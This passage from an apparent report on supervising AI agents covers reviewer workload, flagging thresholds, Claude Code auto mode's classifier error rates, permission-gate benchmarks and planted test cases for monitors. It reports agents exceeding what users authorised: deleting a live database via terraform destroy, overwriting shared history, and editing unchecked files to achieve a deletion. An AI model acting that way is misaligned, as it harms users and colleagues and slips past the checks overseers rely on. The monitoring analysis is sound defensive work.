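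These numbers come largely from the experience of companies on the committees, according to an article by the equipment maker Emerson. Experiments suggest people can handle more. Uhack (2010) found in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room operators* that performance dropped severely between ten and twenty alarms in ten minutes. A 2015 article with the same title recommends a maximum of one alarm a minute, ten times the guideline target. In another test, reported in Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, professional operators took 19 to 26 seconds per alarm and fell behind at 30 alarms in ten minutes. This fits the capacity constraint, since 30 alarms at 26 seconds each take 13 minutes.

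The experiments timed the response to an alarm, while the guidelines also allow time to check whether the response worked. In the running example, each monitor receives 14 flagged actions an hour, which would count as poor under the guidelines. But their target is too strict for a monitor working through a queue, because reviewing is the monitor's whole job, while a plant operator also has a process to run between alarms. The target better suits someone who supervises agents live and has to check afterwards that an intervention worked.

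Many plants do not follow the guidance. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the recommended 144 alarms a day with actual averages of 900 to 2,000. It also describes the 1998 explosions at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, which killed two people. Operators there received 300 to 400 alarms a day, and 8,500 during one incident, so they had little choice but to routinely ignore alarms. HSE typically assumes that even in a well-designed system, an operator will fail to respond correctly one time in ten.

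#### Heartbeats

Some hospital staff watch many patients' heart rhythms on screens. *Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry* (2015) reports a trial that randomly assigned 42 technicians and nurses to watch 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients for four hours. During that time, a simulated patient went into ventricular fibrillation, a heart rhythm that is fatal without rapid treatment. Responses slowed as the load increased, and participants watching 48 patients failed to respond within 20 seconds significantly more often than any other group.

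Before the trial, no guideline covered how many patients one person should monitor. One person may monitor anywhere from 16 to 72, according to Veeva's trial registry entry, *Effect of monitoring system design on response time to cardiac arrhythmias*. Segall, Joines and Baldwin (2022) later staged simulated emergencies in real hospital units. Responses were slower where nurses felt busier, and their experience made no difference to response speed.

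The trial does not yield a safe number, even for hospitals, because performance declined across the range of loads tested and each group had only eight or nine people. A deployer should copy its method by randomly assigning monitors different loads and timing their response to the same planted emergency. This would show how much more harm monitors miss with each extra agent or action, which is the figure missing from the calculation for the seventh monitor.

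### One person and several agents

A deployer whose monitors watch agents live needs to know how many agents one person can supervise. Robotics researchers call this number fan-out. The usual formula, which Olsen and Goodrich proposed in 2003, appears in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023):

fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator must spend each time the robot needs attention. If an agent can run alone for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of a monitor's time, fan-out, the number of agents one monitor can handle, is (27 + 3) ÷ 3, or ten. This is the capacity constraint in another form, because ten agents that each need three minutes every half hour take up all of the monitor's time. A monitor who keeps 30% of that time free can handle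 seven.

In earlier robot experiments that the same paper cites, operators commanded eight to twelve robots at once. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a search task in which adding robots beyond about eight brought little benefit, but reports that some other tasks have no such plateau. *FleetScape* (2026) timed pilots supervising a fleet of drones. Each drone needed attention every 263 seconds on average. Launching a drone took about 5 seconds of the pilot's attention, taking manual control took 38, and planning a new route took 51. Launches were about half of all interactions, so the average interaction took between 22 and 28 seconds. At that rate, one pilot could handle roughly nine to twelve drones.

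Fan-out is riskier to use for AI agents because neglect time is so hard to define. An agent can work perfectly for 26 minutes and delete a database in the next one, with no gradual decline to measure. Nothing about Grigorev's agent would have suggested a short neglect time until it proposed `terraform destroy`. The formula is reasonable if the agent must stop and ask before doing anything dangerous, since ignoring it then causes only delay. If the agent can do serious damage without asking, a fan-out of ten means only that a person can keep ten agents busy, and they may not be able to keep all ten safe.

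### What reviewers do when time is short

Evidence from the US patent office suggests that overloaded reviewers mostly err by approving things they should have refused.

Patent examiners spend 19 hours on an application on average. Each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts the time they are allowed by 10–15%, and the most senior examiners get about half as long as the most junior. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions and found that they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents as their time shrank. In the underlying data on 1.4 million applications, examiners at one senior grade had a grant rate 29% higher than those at a junior grade, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed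 Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019).

That last comparison could simply mean that lenient examiners get promoted, so it matters that Frakes and Wasserman followed the same people over time. The effect of experience is harder to rule out, because senior examiners might grant more patents by being better at recognising good ones. However, the legal review site Jotwell reports that the extra patents seem to contain more mistakes, judging by later challenges in the United States and foreign offices' decisions on the same inventions.

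The leniency probably arises because the law presumes an application meets the requirements when it is filed. Approval is therefore the default, and refusal takes work. Frakes and Wasserman explain that an examiner who has too little time may search less and grant an undeserved patent. A monitor with a queue of flagged actions is in much the same position. Three minutes is far less than 19 hours, so the size of the effect will not carry over, but a shortage of time will probably make monitors more lenient too.

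The patent research includes a calculation like the one for the seventh monitor. Jotwell cites an estimate that more examination time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in patent prosecution and litigation costs alone. By those figures, the American government has given patent examiners too little time for years. A deployer could easily make the same mistake, because it pays for the reviewers while much of the harm falls on other people.

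### When the load exceeds the cap

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the Gradient Institute's framework for Australia's industry department, recommends that organisations set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, risk tier and period. If the load exceeds that maximum, the system must slow the agents down, pause the low-priority ones or bring in more reviewers. The organisation should also track signs of trouble, including the age of the queue, approvals per hour, the time spent on each item and how often reviewers catch planted errors.

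The framework gives no numbers and is not binding, but a claimant could cite it as evidence that a reasonable deployer would have known to set some limit. It is much more specific than the EU rule that oversight must be effective. In the running example, a limit by risk tier might have each monitor review no more than 70 actions a day, including no more than nine deletions.

Hiring and training a monitor takes weeks, so on the day of an overload, a company without trained people in reserve has to slow or pause its agents. *SARC* adds a rule for actions already in the queue. The system must refuse any action that nobody can review within its "reversibility window", the time before it becomes harder or more expensive to undo. In the paper's example, the system holds a purchase order of €50,000 or more for ten minutes and denies it if nobody has reviewed it by then. Lack of time therefore leads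 to refusal, the reverse of the problem at the patent office.

Automatic refusal can also cause damage. If the time for review runs out when an agent has moved half a database, refusal may leave a website broken, and a refused payment may miss a deadline. The deployer has to decide in advance where each type of task can safely stop, and have the agent ask for approval there. It should also record a shortage of reviewers as the cause of these refusals. Otherwise monitors will be blamed for the delays, and the easiest way for them to avoid blame is to approve actions faster.

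Another remedy is to make the agents produce fewer flagged actions. *SARC* suggests giving an agent a summary of the rules so that it avoids proposing actions that will need review. If a queue is badly overloaded, halving the number of flagged actions this way may help more than adding staff. The deployer could also raise the threshold for flagging, but that lets more actions through unseen, so the decision should be based on risk, not made just to shorten the queue.

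Naito explains that hiring alone eventually fails when the work grows by a fixed percentage each year and the number of monitors grows by a fixed amount. If flagged actions grow by 30% a year, six monitors with 30% of their time free would have none left after about 16 months, and a seventh would postpone that by seven months. Only slower growth in the number of flagged actions makes a lasting difference.

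But Naito's argument is about institutions such as patent offices and courts, where anyone can submit as much as they like. A deployer, by contrast, decides how many agents to run and how fast, so it cannot use the volume of work to excuse an overloaded monitor.

Monitors also have some responsibility, since approving actions unread is deliberate neglect even if a manager would prefer it. A monitor who stops at the cap, reports the backlog and leaves the remaining actions waiting has a good defence, provided the company has given them the authority to do so. Reid and colleagues recommend that reviewers be able to stop an agent, pause a workflow and revoke its access to tools. If a monitor lacks those powers, the agents may carry on without approval.

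## Where to set the threshold for flagging an action

The automated check gives each action a risk score and flags the action for a monitor if the score is at or above a threshold. A deployer can shorten its monitors' queue by raising the threshold, which reduces false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. Unless the scores separate harmful actions from harmless ones perfectly, any threshold will produce some false alarms or miss some harmful actions.

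Software that restricts an agent's access involves the same trade-off. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compared classifiers that predict which permissions an agent needs for a task. RoBERTa-large left less risk than Claude Haiku, but it took away a permission the agent needed in 21% of tasks, compared with 11% for Haiku. The better choice depends on whether the software enforces its verdicts or only records them. If it only records them, RoBERTa-large's extra false alarms interrupt nobody, but if it enforces them, about a fifth of the tasks fail.

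### The rule for a perfect reviewer

Suppose that monitors never tire and always decide correctly. Let p be the chance that a particular action is harmful, L the loss if it goes ahead, and c the cost of a false alarm. Letting the action through costs p × L on average. Flagging it costs (1 − p) × c, ignoring the few minutes a monitor spends on an action that does turn out to be harmful. The check should therefore flag the action if

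p × L > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c ÷ (c + L)

In the running example, a monitor who costs $400 a day spends about $4 worth of time on a three-minute review. The delay adds $1, so c is $5. If the average harmful action costs $50,000, the check should flag any action with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful.

That chance depends partly on the base rate, b, which is the share of all actions that are harmful. It also depends on how much more often harmful actions receive a given score than harmless ones do. If R is that ratio, the rule becomes

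R > [(1 − b) ÷ b] × (c ÷ L)

The company's base rate is 4 in 40,000, so at a loss of $50,000, R only has to exceed 1, which means the check should flag any action whose score is more typical of harmful actions than of harmless ones. If the average loss were $500, R would have to exceed 100, and if harmful actions were also ten times rarer, it would have to exceed 1,000. The rule has the same form as the formula for a monitor's best criterion, but here the deployer chooses the threshold.

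Suppose the company is choosing between two thresholds. The high one flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones, and the low one flags 99% and 5%. With the low threshold, the monitors would receive another 0.36 harmful actions and 1,600 harmless ones a day. If reviewers were perfect, this would prevent another $18,000 of expected loss a day and add $8,000 in false-alarm costs, so the company should choose the low threshold.

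### What happens when the monitors are overloaded

The calculation assumes the company can buy as many perfect reviews as it wants at $5 each, but it has six monitors with 1,800 minutes a day between them. All the figures below are assumptions or are calculated from assumptions, and the monitors' catch rates are the least certain.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged | 90% | 99% |
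| Harmless actions flagged | 1% | 5% |
| Flagged actions per day | 404 | 2,004 |
| Time available for each | 4.5 minutes | 54 seconds |
| Monitors' catch rate | 60% | 10% |
| Harmful actions stopped overall | 54% | 10% |

At the high threshold, each monitor reviews about 67 actions a day, just under the cap of 70. At the low threshold, each has 334 to review. The check flags more of the harmful actions at this threshold, but the monitors approve nearly all of them, so the company stops 0.4 harmful actions a day instead of 2.2.

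The 10% catch rate is a guess, but the low threshold would be worse even if the guess were much too pessimistic. For the low threshold to do as well as the high one, monitors would have to catch 54.5% of the harmful actions they see, so their catch rate could fall by only five or six percentage points, even though they would have a fifth as much time for each action.

The simple rule ignores the attention that each flagged action takes from the others. If the catch rate falls evenly from 60% to 10% over the extra 1,600 actions, each extra action lowers it by about 0.03 percentage points. With 3.6 harmful flagged actions a day at $50,000 each, that adds about $56 of expected loss, raising the cost of a false alarm from $5 to about $61. Because the monitors also miss 40% of the harmful actions they review, flagging an action is worthwhile only if its chance of being harmful exceeds about 1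 in 500, twenty times the threshold for perfect reviewers. *Queue & AI* similarly finds that, because checking causes delay, a draft must be riskier to be worth checking when reviewers are busier.

The company could keep the low threshold if it had 29 monitors reviewing 70 actions each, but the extra 23 would cost $9,200 a day. If all 29 caught 60% of the harmful actions flagged, the company would stop 59.4% of all harmful actions instead of 54%, or one more every four or five days. Under the Hand formula, the extra staff are worth the money only if the average loss exceeds about $43,000. A deployer facing losses that large may have to pay for both the lower threshold and the staff. Lowering the threshold without hiring anyone would make its clients less safe, although it might look more cautious to an auditor who only counts flagged actions.

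### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this problem with 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. They included installing a software package, rewriting the history of a project, and deleting a folder that looks important but is easy to recreate. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Software gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100.

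Turan first assumed a perfect reviewer and set penalties of 1 for flagging a safe action, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that should be blocked. Flagging nearly everything gave the lowest total penalty, because the software scored some dangerous actions so low that catching them all meant flagging virtually every safe one too.

Turan then made the reviewer tire. If ℓ is the number of actions already reviewed and C is the reviewer's capacity, the chance of a correct decision on a dangerous action is

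r(ℓ) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)]

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviews makes no mistakes in the first 25. Each further review lowers the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, so it is 60% after 45 reviews and reaches its minimum of 20% after 65. The table shows the safest share of actions to flag at three capacities.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to flag | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are flagged |
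|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's model, flagging every action is worse than flagging selectively at every capacity, even though the software that chooses which actions to flag is not very good. But this result follows from the model's assumptions about fatigue. Turan did not measure how quickly real people tire, and acknowledges that a different fatigue curve would need a human study. The model also gives the reviewer no breaks and assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, which the experiments on real reviewers do not support.

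The 64% should not be a target, because two thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, compared with 1 in 10,000 in the running example. A company that flagged 64% of 40,000 daily actions would send its monitors 25,600. The model also leaves out monitors' tendency to miss harmful actions because they are rare, which would make excessive flagging even more damaging.

Turan also tested how far reviewers agree about what is risky, using three AI personas instead of people: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less. If they disagree as much, a deployer has to decide whose view of risk to follow before it can set a threshold. It should record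 that decision, because after an accident a claimant will easily find an expert who would have flagged the action.

### Changing the threshold during the day

If people tire, a fixed threshold may be too high in the morning and too low by late afternoon. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) trained software to account for fatigue when deciding which cases to pass to a person. It tracks how many cases the person has handled, and can handle a hard case itself if the person is probably too tired to do better. In their tests, it was more accurate than methods that assume constant human performance when both passed on the same share of cases.

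The people in these tests were simulated too, though their performance improved during a warm-up period before it declined. The cases were mostly images to classify, and every mistake counted equally. Zhang and colleagues also cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 was normal, and the obvious remedy there was to limit the number of cases read in a day.

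A threshold that rises in the afternoon would also be awkward to defend in court. A client whose database was deleted at four could point out that the same command would have been flagged for a monitor at ten in the morning. Changing monitors or pausing low-priority agents would avoid giving some clients less protection than others. Related safety research assumes that people can audit only a fixed share of an AI system's actions, and has them audit the most suspicious ones.

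### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Some deployers now let software make most of these decisions without a monitor. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, takes over most approvals from the user. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the order of decisions as of November 2026. The user's or employer's rules generally apply first. Claude Code then allows read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which allows or blocks it.

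When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually tries another approach. A false alarm therefore often leads to one retry instead of taking up several minutes of a person's time, so the threshold can be lower. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage, changes to live systems, and `terraform destroy`. It would presumably have stopped the command that deleted Grigorev's course platform, at least at first. But a user can clear many of these blocks by naming the action and what makes it dangerous, and Grigorev might have done so without knowing what the state file contained.

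If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Users cannot change these limits. Approving the requested action turns auto mode back on. The pause gives a person a chance to notice a problem, but it also interrupts them when the agent is stuck and clicking "approve" is the quickest way to get it moving. In automated runs with nobody to ask, the blocked action does not run but the agent continues its task, so a deployer that runs agents overnight should probably set up its own alert.

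The classifier works in two stages, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for both. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. The second reasons about the actions the first blocks and allows most of them.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

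If the company in the running example used only the first stage to choose which actions its monitors review, they would receive about 3,400 a day and have 32 seconds for each. With both stages, they would receive about 163 a day and have 11 minutes for each. They would see fewer of the harmful actions but have time to look up what each command would affect.

The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the false alarm rate. It comes from 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorised, while the false alarm rate comes from 10,000 actions by Anthropic's employees. The true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not authorise an agent to overwrite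 the project's shared history.

### Harm in real use

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, scored 7 out of 10 for severity. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

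The percentages do not show how often harm occurs in ordinary use, so they are weaker evidence for auto mode than they appear. The sample consisted only of sessions that Anthropic's safety software had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Suppose users ran the same number of sessions in each mode and each mode produced ten seriously harmful ones. If the software flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. To rule out this explanation, Anthropic would need to publish the total number of sessions in each mode, including unflagged ones.

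Users had also chosen their mode, because auto mode became the default only in August. Those who turned it on may have been more experienced or given their agents different work. Manual approval also does not mean that a person saw every command, because by June almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, so part of its advantage may come from checking commands that nobody reviewed before. The comparison is still useful to a deployer whose staff use similar rules, but it cannot show that the classifier would outperform an attentive monitor.

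### Why the miss rate ranges from 11% to 81%

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, reported a far worse result for an earlier version of auto mode. They tested the April version on AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests they wrote for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting stale files. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that affected something the user had not authorised (81%). Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks on newer software in November.

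| Test of auto mode | Harmful or unauthorised actions | Share let through |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dangerous commands, also shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Anthropic's real cases of overreach | 52 | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | 142 | 81% |
| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | 24 | 54% |

The tests differ mainly in how hard the actions were to recognise. Anthropic's commands for the testers were clearly dangerous, and someone had refused or reported each of its 52 real cases. Ji and colleagues deliberately made the requests vague and put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" in a range of ticket numbers that also included a colleague's jobs. Ji and colleagues do not consider their 81% comparable with Anthropic's 17%, and neither figure is a general miss rate.

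The 81% also includes actions that the classifier never checked. Agents made 93 of the 253 changes in the test by editing files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. For instance, when an agent could not find the command for deleting stored files, it edited the file that listed them. Of the actions it did check, the classifier let through 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones. A deployer should therefore calculate its catch rate from everything its agents do, including actions that its classifier never checks.

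The classifier was also more cautious with live or shared systems than with test systems. It let through 75% of unauthorised actions on live or shared systems, compared with 88% on test systems, but it blocked 35% of authorised actions, compared with 9%. This is roughly the effect of lowering a threshold, and it caused many more interruptions because the scores still did not separate authorised from unauthorised actions well.

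Yang and colleagues found that stating the permitted scope is a more effective remedy. They tested three products and collected 143 unauthorised actions, of which 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a request to delete stale files might not mention that only the user's own files were allowed. When the researchers added one sentence stating the scope, the share of unauthorised actions that Claude Code's check let through fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of authorised actions it blocked fell from 42% to 2%. Changing the threshold could not have reduced both. The agents also proposed no unauthorised actions in any of the 384 tasks repeated with the scope stated.

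The sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which real instructions often are not. The sample for Claude Code was also tiny, and on three occasions its check let through 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions. The drop from 81% in April to 54% in November does not measure progress, because the later test used a different agent and counted only actions that reached the check. Even so, the improvement from stating the scope was large and appeared in all three products. Using a stronger model for the check did not really improve any of them.

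A deployer can write "only files belonging to the person who asked" with almost no effort, so leaving it out would be hard to defend under the Hand formula. A monitor who sees only the vague request could not be expected to enforce an unwritten limit.

### Which actions software can decide alone

Under the threshold rule, when a false alarm costs $5 and the reviewer is perfect, the check should flag a $50 payment only if the chance that the payment is wrong exceeds 9%. The threshold falls to 0.1% for a $5,000 payment and 0.001% for a $500,000 payment. Few checks can reliably tell a 0.001% risk from a 0.01% one, so for very large losses the practical rule is to send every action to a monitor, whatever its score.

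Reversibility matters because it limits the deployer's loss from a mistake to the repair and the delay. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes by reversibility. The first three columns below show seven of these classes, and the last column is a suggested starting point for deciding who should approve the actions in each.

| Class | Examples | Can it be undone? | Who decides |
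|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Searching case files | Nothing to undo | Software |
| Draft | Emails, memos | Yes | Software |
| Write internally | Case notes, tickets | Yes | Software |
| Commit internally | Merging code, closing a case | Partly | Software below the threshold, otherwise a monitor |
| Limited transactions | Blocking a card | Partly | Software below the threshold, otherwise a monitor |
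| Move funds | Releasing a wire transfer | No | A monitor, except for small sums |
| Change access or infrastructure | Altering permissions, deploying to live systems | No, and it can increase what the agent is able to do | A monitor |

By this ordering, an agent that reads files with no supervision is less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. Reading can still lead to harm, because an agent can later put confidential records in an email.

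Deployers already use rules of this kind. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system whose agents can freely read logs and edit the user's project files. At its standard approval setting, the user must confirm any change elsewhere in their home folder, because one of those files might control the agent's own permissions. The user must also confirm each computing job before it is submitted, even if they have turned off prompts for routine commands. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who lets agents run alone but reviews anything they send to other teams. Nuro's engineers also ban the most dangerous commands outright, so no one has to judge them.

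These categories work only if somebody knows what a command will do. In two cases described in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested. One command ran a deployment tool that also overwrote source code, and the other ran a database update that also deleted three tables. The paper proposes running the command in an isolated copy first and reporting what changed. For the database, the report showed it shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, enough reason to block the command. The typical approval took about three seconds, no longer than without the report. A deployer could give the same report to its monitors, though it cannot rehearse a bank transfer this way.

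Another approach is to give an agent more independence as it builds a good record. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a practitioner's rule that an agent may perform a type of action alone once people have approved about 95% of its proposals without changes, except that irreversible or far-reaching actions always need approval. The exception is sensible, but nobody has tested the 95% threshold, and the approval rate seems a poor measure of safety. Claude Code users already approve more than 95% of permission prompts, so reviewers who approve without reading would quickly qualify almost everything for automatic approval. Correct decisions on planted test cases would be better evidence.

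Software can also decide only the cases it is confident about. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether a person would let an agent share particular data. The model was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time in the cases where it was most confident. Under the rule above, a 5.6% error rate would be acceptable for $50 payments but not for $5,000 ones. Confidence therefore can't replace an assessment of how much harm a mistake would do.

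An action still needs permission when its estimated harm is low. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, the check in OpenAI's Codex rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium in risk, and approved 16 of them. Its explanations usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible. That may be reasonable for a stray temporary file, but a colleague who lost a computing job would probably object. If the deployer has forbidden an action, the check should block it or send it to a monitor even when the likely damage is slight.

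Scoring each action separately can also miss harm that accumulates. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that is willing to risk $250,000 a day and has 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. On an ordinary day, the agents stay well within the company's limit. Then a supplier's price rises and all 50 buy at once, committing up to $2.5 million through individually permitted orders. A lower threshold for each order could catch this, but it would also flag harmless orders every day. Monitors can avoid those daily flags by keeping a running total and holding every further order for review once the agents have committed $250,000.

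## Testing monitors and auditing what was never flagged

The running example assumes that monitors catch 60% of the harmful actions they see, and that the automated check lets another 0.4 harmful actions a day through unflagged. A real company would have to measure both figures, because its approval log contains neither. The log records only who approved an action, when, and how long it was open. A harmful action that a monitor approved looks like any other entry until somebody discovers the damage.

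### Signs of nominal review

An approval rate near 100% is an obvious warning sign, but it is hard to interpret because few flagged actions are harmful. Of the 420 actions flagged each day, 3.6 are harmful on average, so a perfect monitor would approve 99.1% of them. On more than half of all days, one monitor's share of 70 actions contains no harmful ones, and approving everything is correct. A longer period is more informative. Over 20 working days, a monitor should see about 12 harmful actions. Someone who catches 60% of them has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of refusing none, so a month without a refusal needs explaining.

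Very short decision times are better evidence, because they can prove that nobody read the item, while long ones prove much less. If a payment request and its invoice run to 200 words, a monitor who approves after four seconds has not read them. The deployer should also separate the times by type of action, or a few ten-minute decisions about deletions will hide many two-second decisions about payments.

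A queue that grows from day to day means the monitors have more work than they can do. But a queue that stays short while flagged actions double may be worse, because the monitors are probably spending half as long on each one.

It also helps to ask monitors about their decisions. Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers a completed workflow and asking them to reconstruct what happened, what evidence the agents used and where somebody could have intervened. The organisation then measures how accurate the answers are and how long they take. A quicker test is to reopen one of yesterday's approvals and ask the monitor what they checked. Nobody remembers 70 routine decisions, so forgetting one means little. But a monitor who cannot say what the command would affect, even with the screen in front of them, probably didn't know when they approved it.

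According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. The law may then treat their decisions as solely automated. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes how this can happen to only some of the people in one process, as when a hiring manager weighs up a successful candidate's score and answers but rejects another candidate with a click because the software gave a low score. Monitors could similarly read every deletion closely but approve payments without checking them.

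These signs can reveal bad reviewing, but a monitor who shows none of them may still miss most harmful actions. To find out, the deployer has to test monitors with actions it already knows to be harmful or harmless.

### False threats in airport X-ray images

Airports have tested baggage screeners with fake threat images for decades, because real bombs are too rare to show how well screeners detect them. Threat image projection software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it inserted the item. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the false image; otherwise, staff search the bag.

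Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software aimed to put a false threat in 2.9% of bags. To check whether the scores reflected screeners' ability to find real threats, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items. Screeners whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

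The scores were therefore useful for comparing screeners, but they overstated how many real threats a screener would find, because the false images were easier to spot on average. An earlier study of two smaller data sets found that scores correlated modestly with covert test results in one and not at all in the other. A deployer should probably treat its monitors' score on planted test cases as an upper limit on their real catch rate.

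### Running planted test cases

A planted test case is a harmless imitation of a harmful action, placed among the real actions a monitor reviews. Actions that went wrong, or nearly did, are the best material. The company could copy Grigorev's case by showing `terraform destroy`, the agent's explanation that this would be cleaner, and a state file that lists a live database. A skilled person with plenty of time should try each case before any monitor sees it. If that person can't find the danger using only what a monitor could look up, the case is unfair. It also helps to write a matching case that is safe to approve, with the same command but a state file that lists only duplicates, because a monitor who refuses both may just be reacting to the word "destroy".

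Making test cases realistic takes some work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, gave 83 professional screeners 600 X-ray images with artificially inserted threats, mixed with harmless images. Threats at an odd angle to everything else were easier to spot. This flaw affected about one image in six, but removing it would have raised the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Artificial-looking images were much more common among loose items in a tray than in packed bags, so the researchers recommend using moderately cluttered bags. For an agent, the equivalent is a test case planted in the middle of a busy, ordinary task, with a believable history and correct ticket numbers.

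Approving a test must have no real effect. Spain's AI supervisory agency restricts planted errors to test environments to avoid causing real ones. Airports avoid this risk because the false bomb they show screeners exists only on the screen. The company can do the same by putting the test in the monitors' queue without connecting it to a working agent.

Twelve tests a day would make up about 3% of the queue, close to the airport's proportion. Each monitor would get two, and together the tests would take 36 of the 1,800 minutes available. They count towards the review load, so the company has to fit them under its cap of 70 actions per monitor. The tests should arrive at random times, including late in the day and when the queue is long, because a test at ten every morning would measure the monitors when they are freshest.

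Monitors should know that some actions are tests, as the airport's screeners did, but not which ones. Their manager should not know which ones either, since a manager who wants good results might drop hints. Somebody on duty must know, so that a refused test doesn't lead colleagues to shut down a live system.

The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's advice on auditing AI, suggests a similar exercise called "mystery shopping", which uses deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. It also calls for a written test plan that sets the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. Writing these down beforehand prevents a deployer from stopping the tests as soon as the results look good.

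After a monitor decides on a test case, the software should tell them that it was a test and whether they were right. If most of the team misses the same case, the display or the procedure probably needs changing. If one monitor repeatedly misses cases that the others catch, training or a lighter load may help. EU rules require extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise people for their scores. A deployer that wants to act on individual scores needs many more tests than it might expect.

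### How many tests are enough

Suppose the monitors catch 30 of 50 planted test cases, or 60%. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If p is the share caught, n the number of tests and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 30 out of 50, this gives an interval of 46% to 72%. The table shows how the interval narrows if the share caught stays at 60%, and how long the tests take at two per monitor per day.

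| Tests | 95% interval | Working days for the team of six | Working days for one monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46% to 72% | 5 | 25 |
| 100 | 50% to 69% | 9 | 50 |
| 300 | 54% to 65% | 25 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 57% to 63% | 84 | 500 |

The company can judge its team within a few weeks, but judging one person to the same precision takes most of a year. However, a team average of 60% could mean that three monitors catch 90% and three catch 30%. The intervals are also accurate only if the results are independent, so showing all six monitors the same case gives less information than showing them six different ones.

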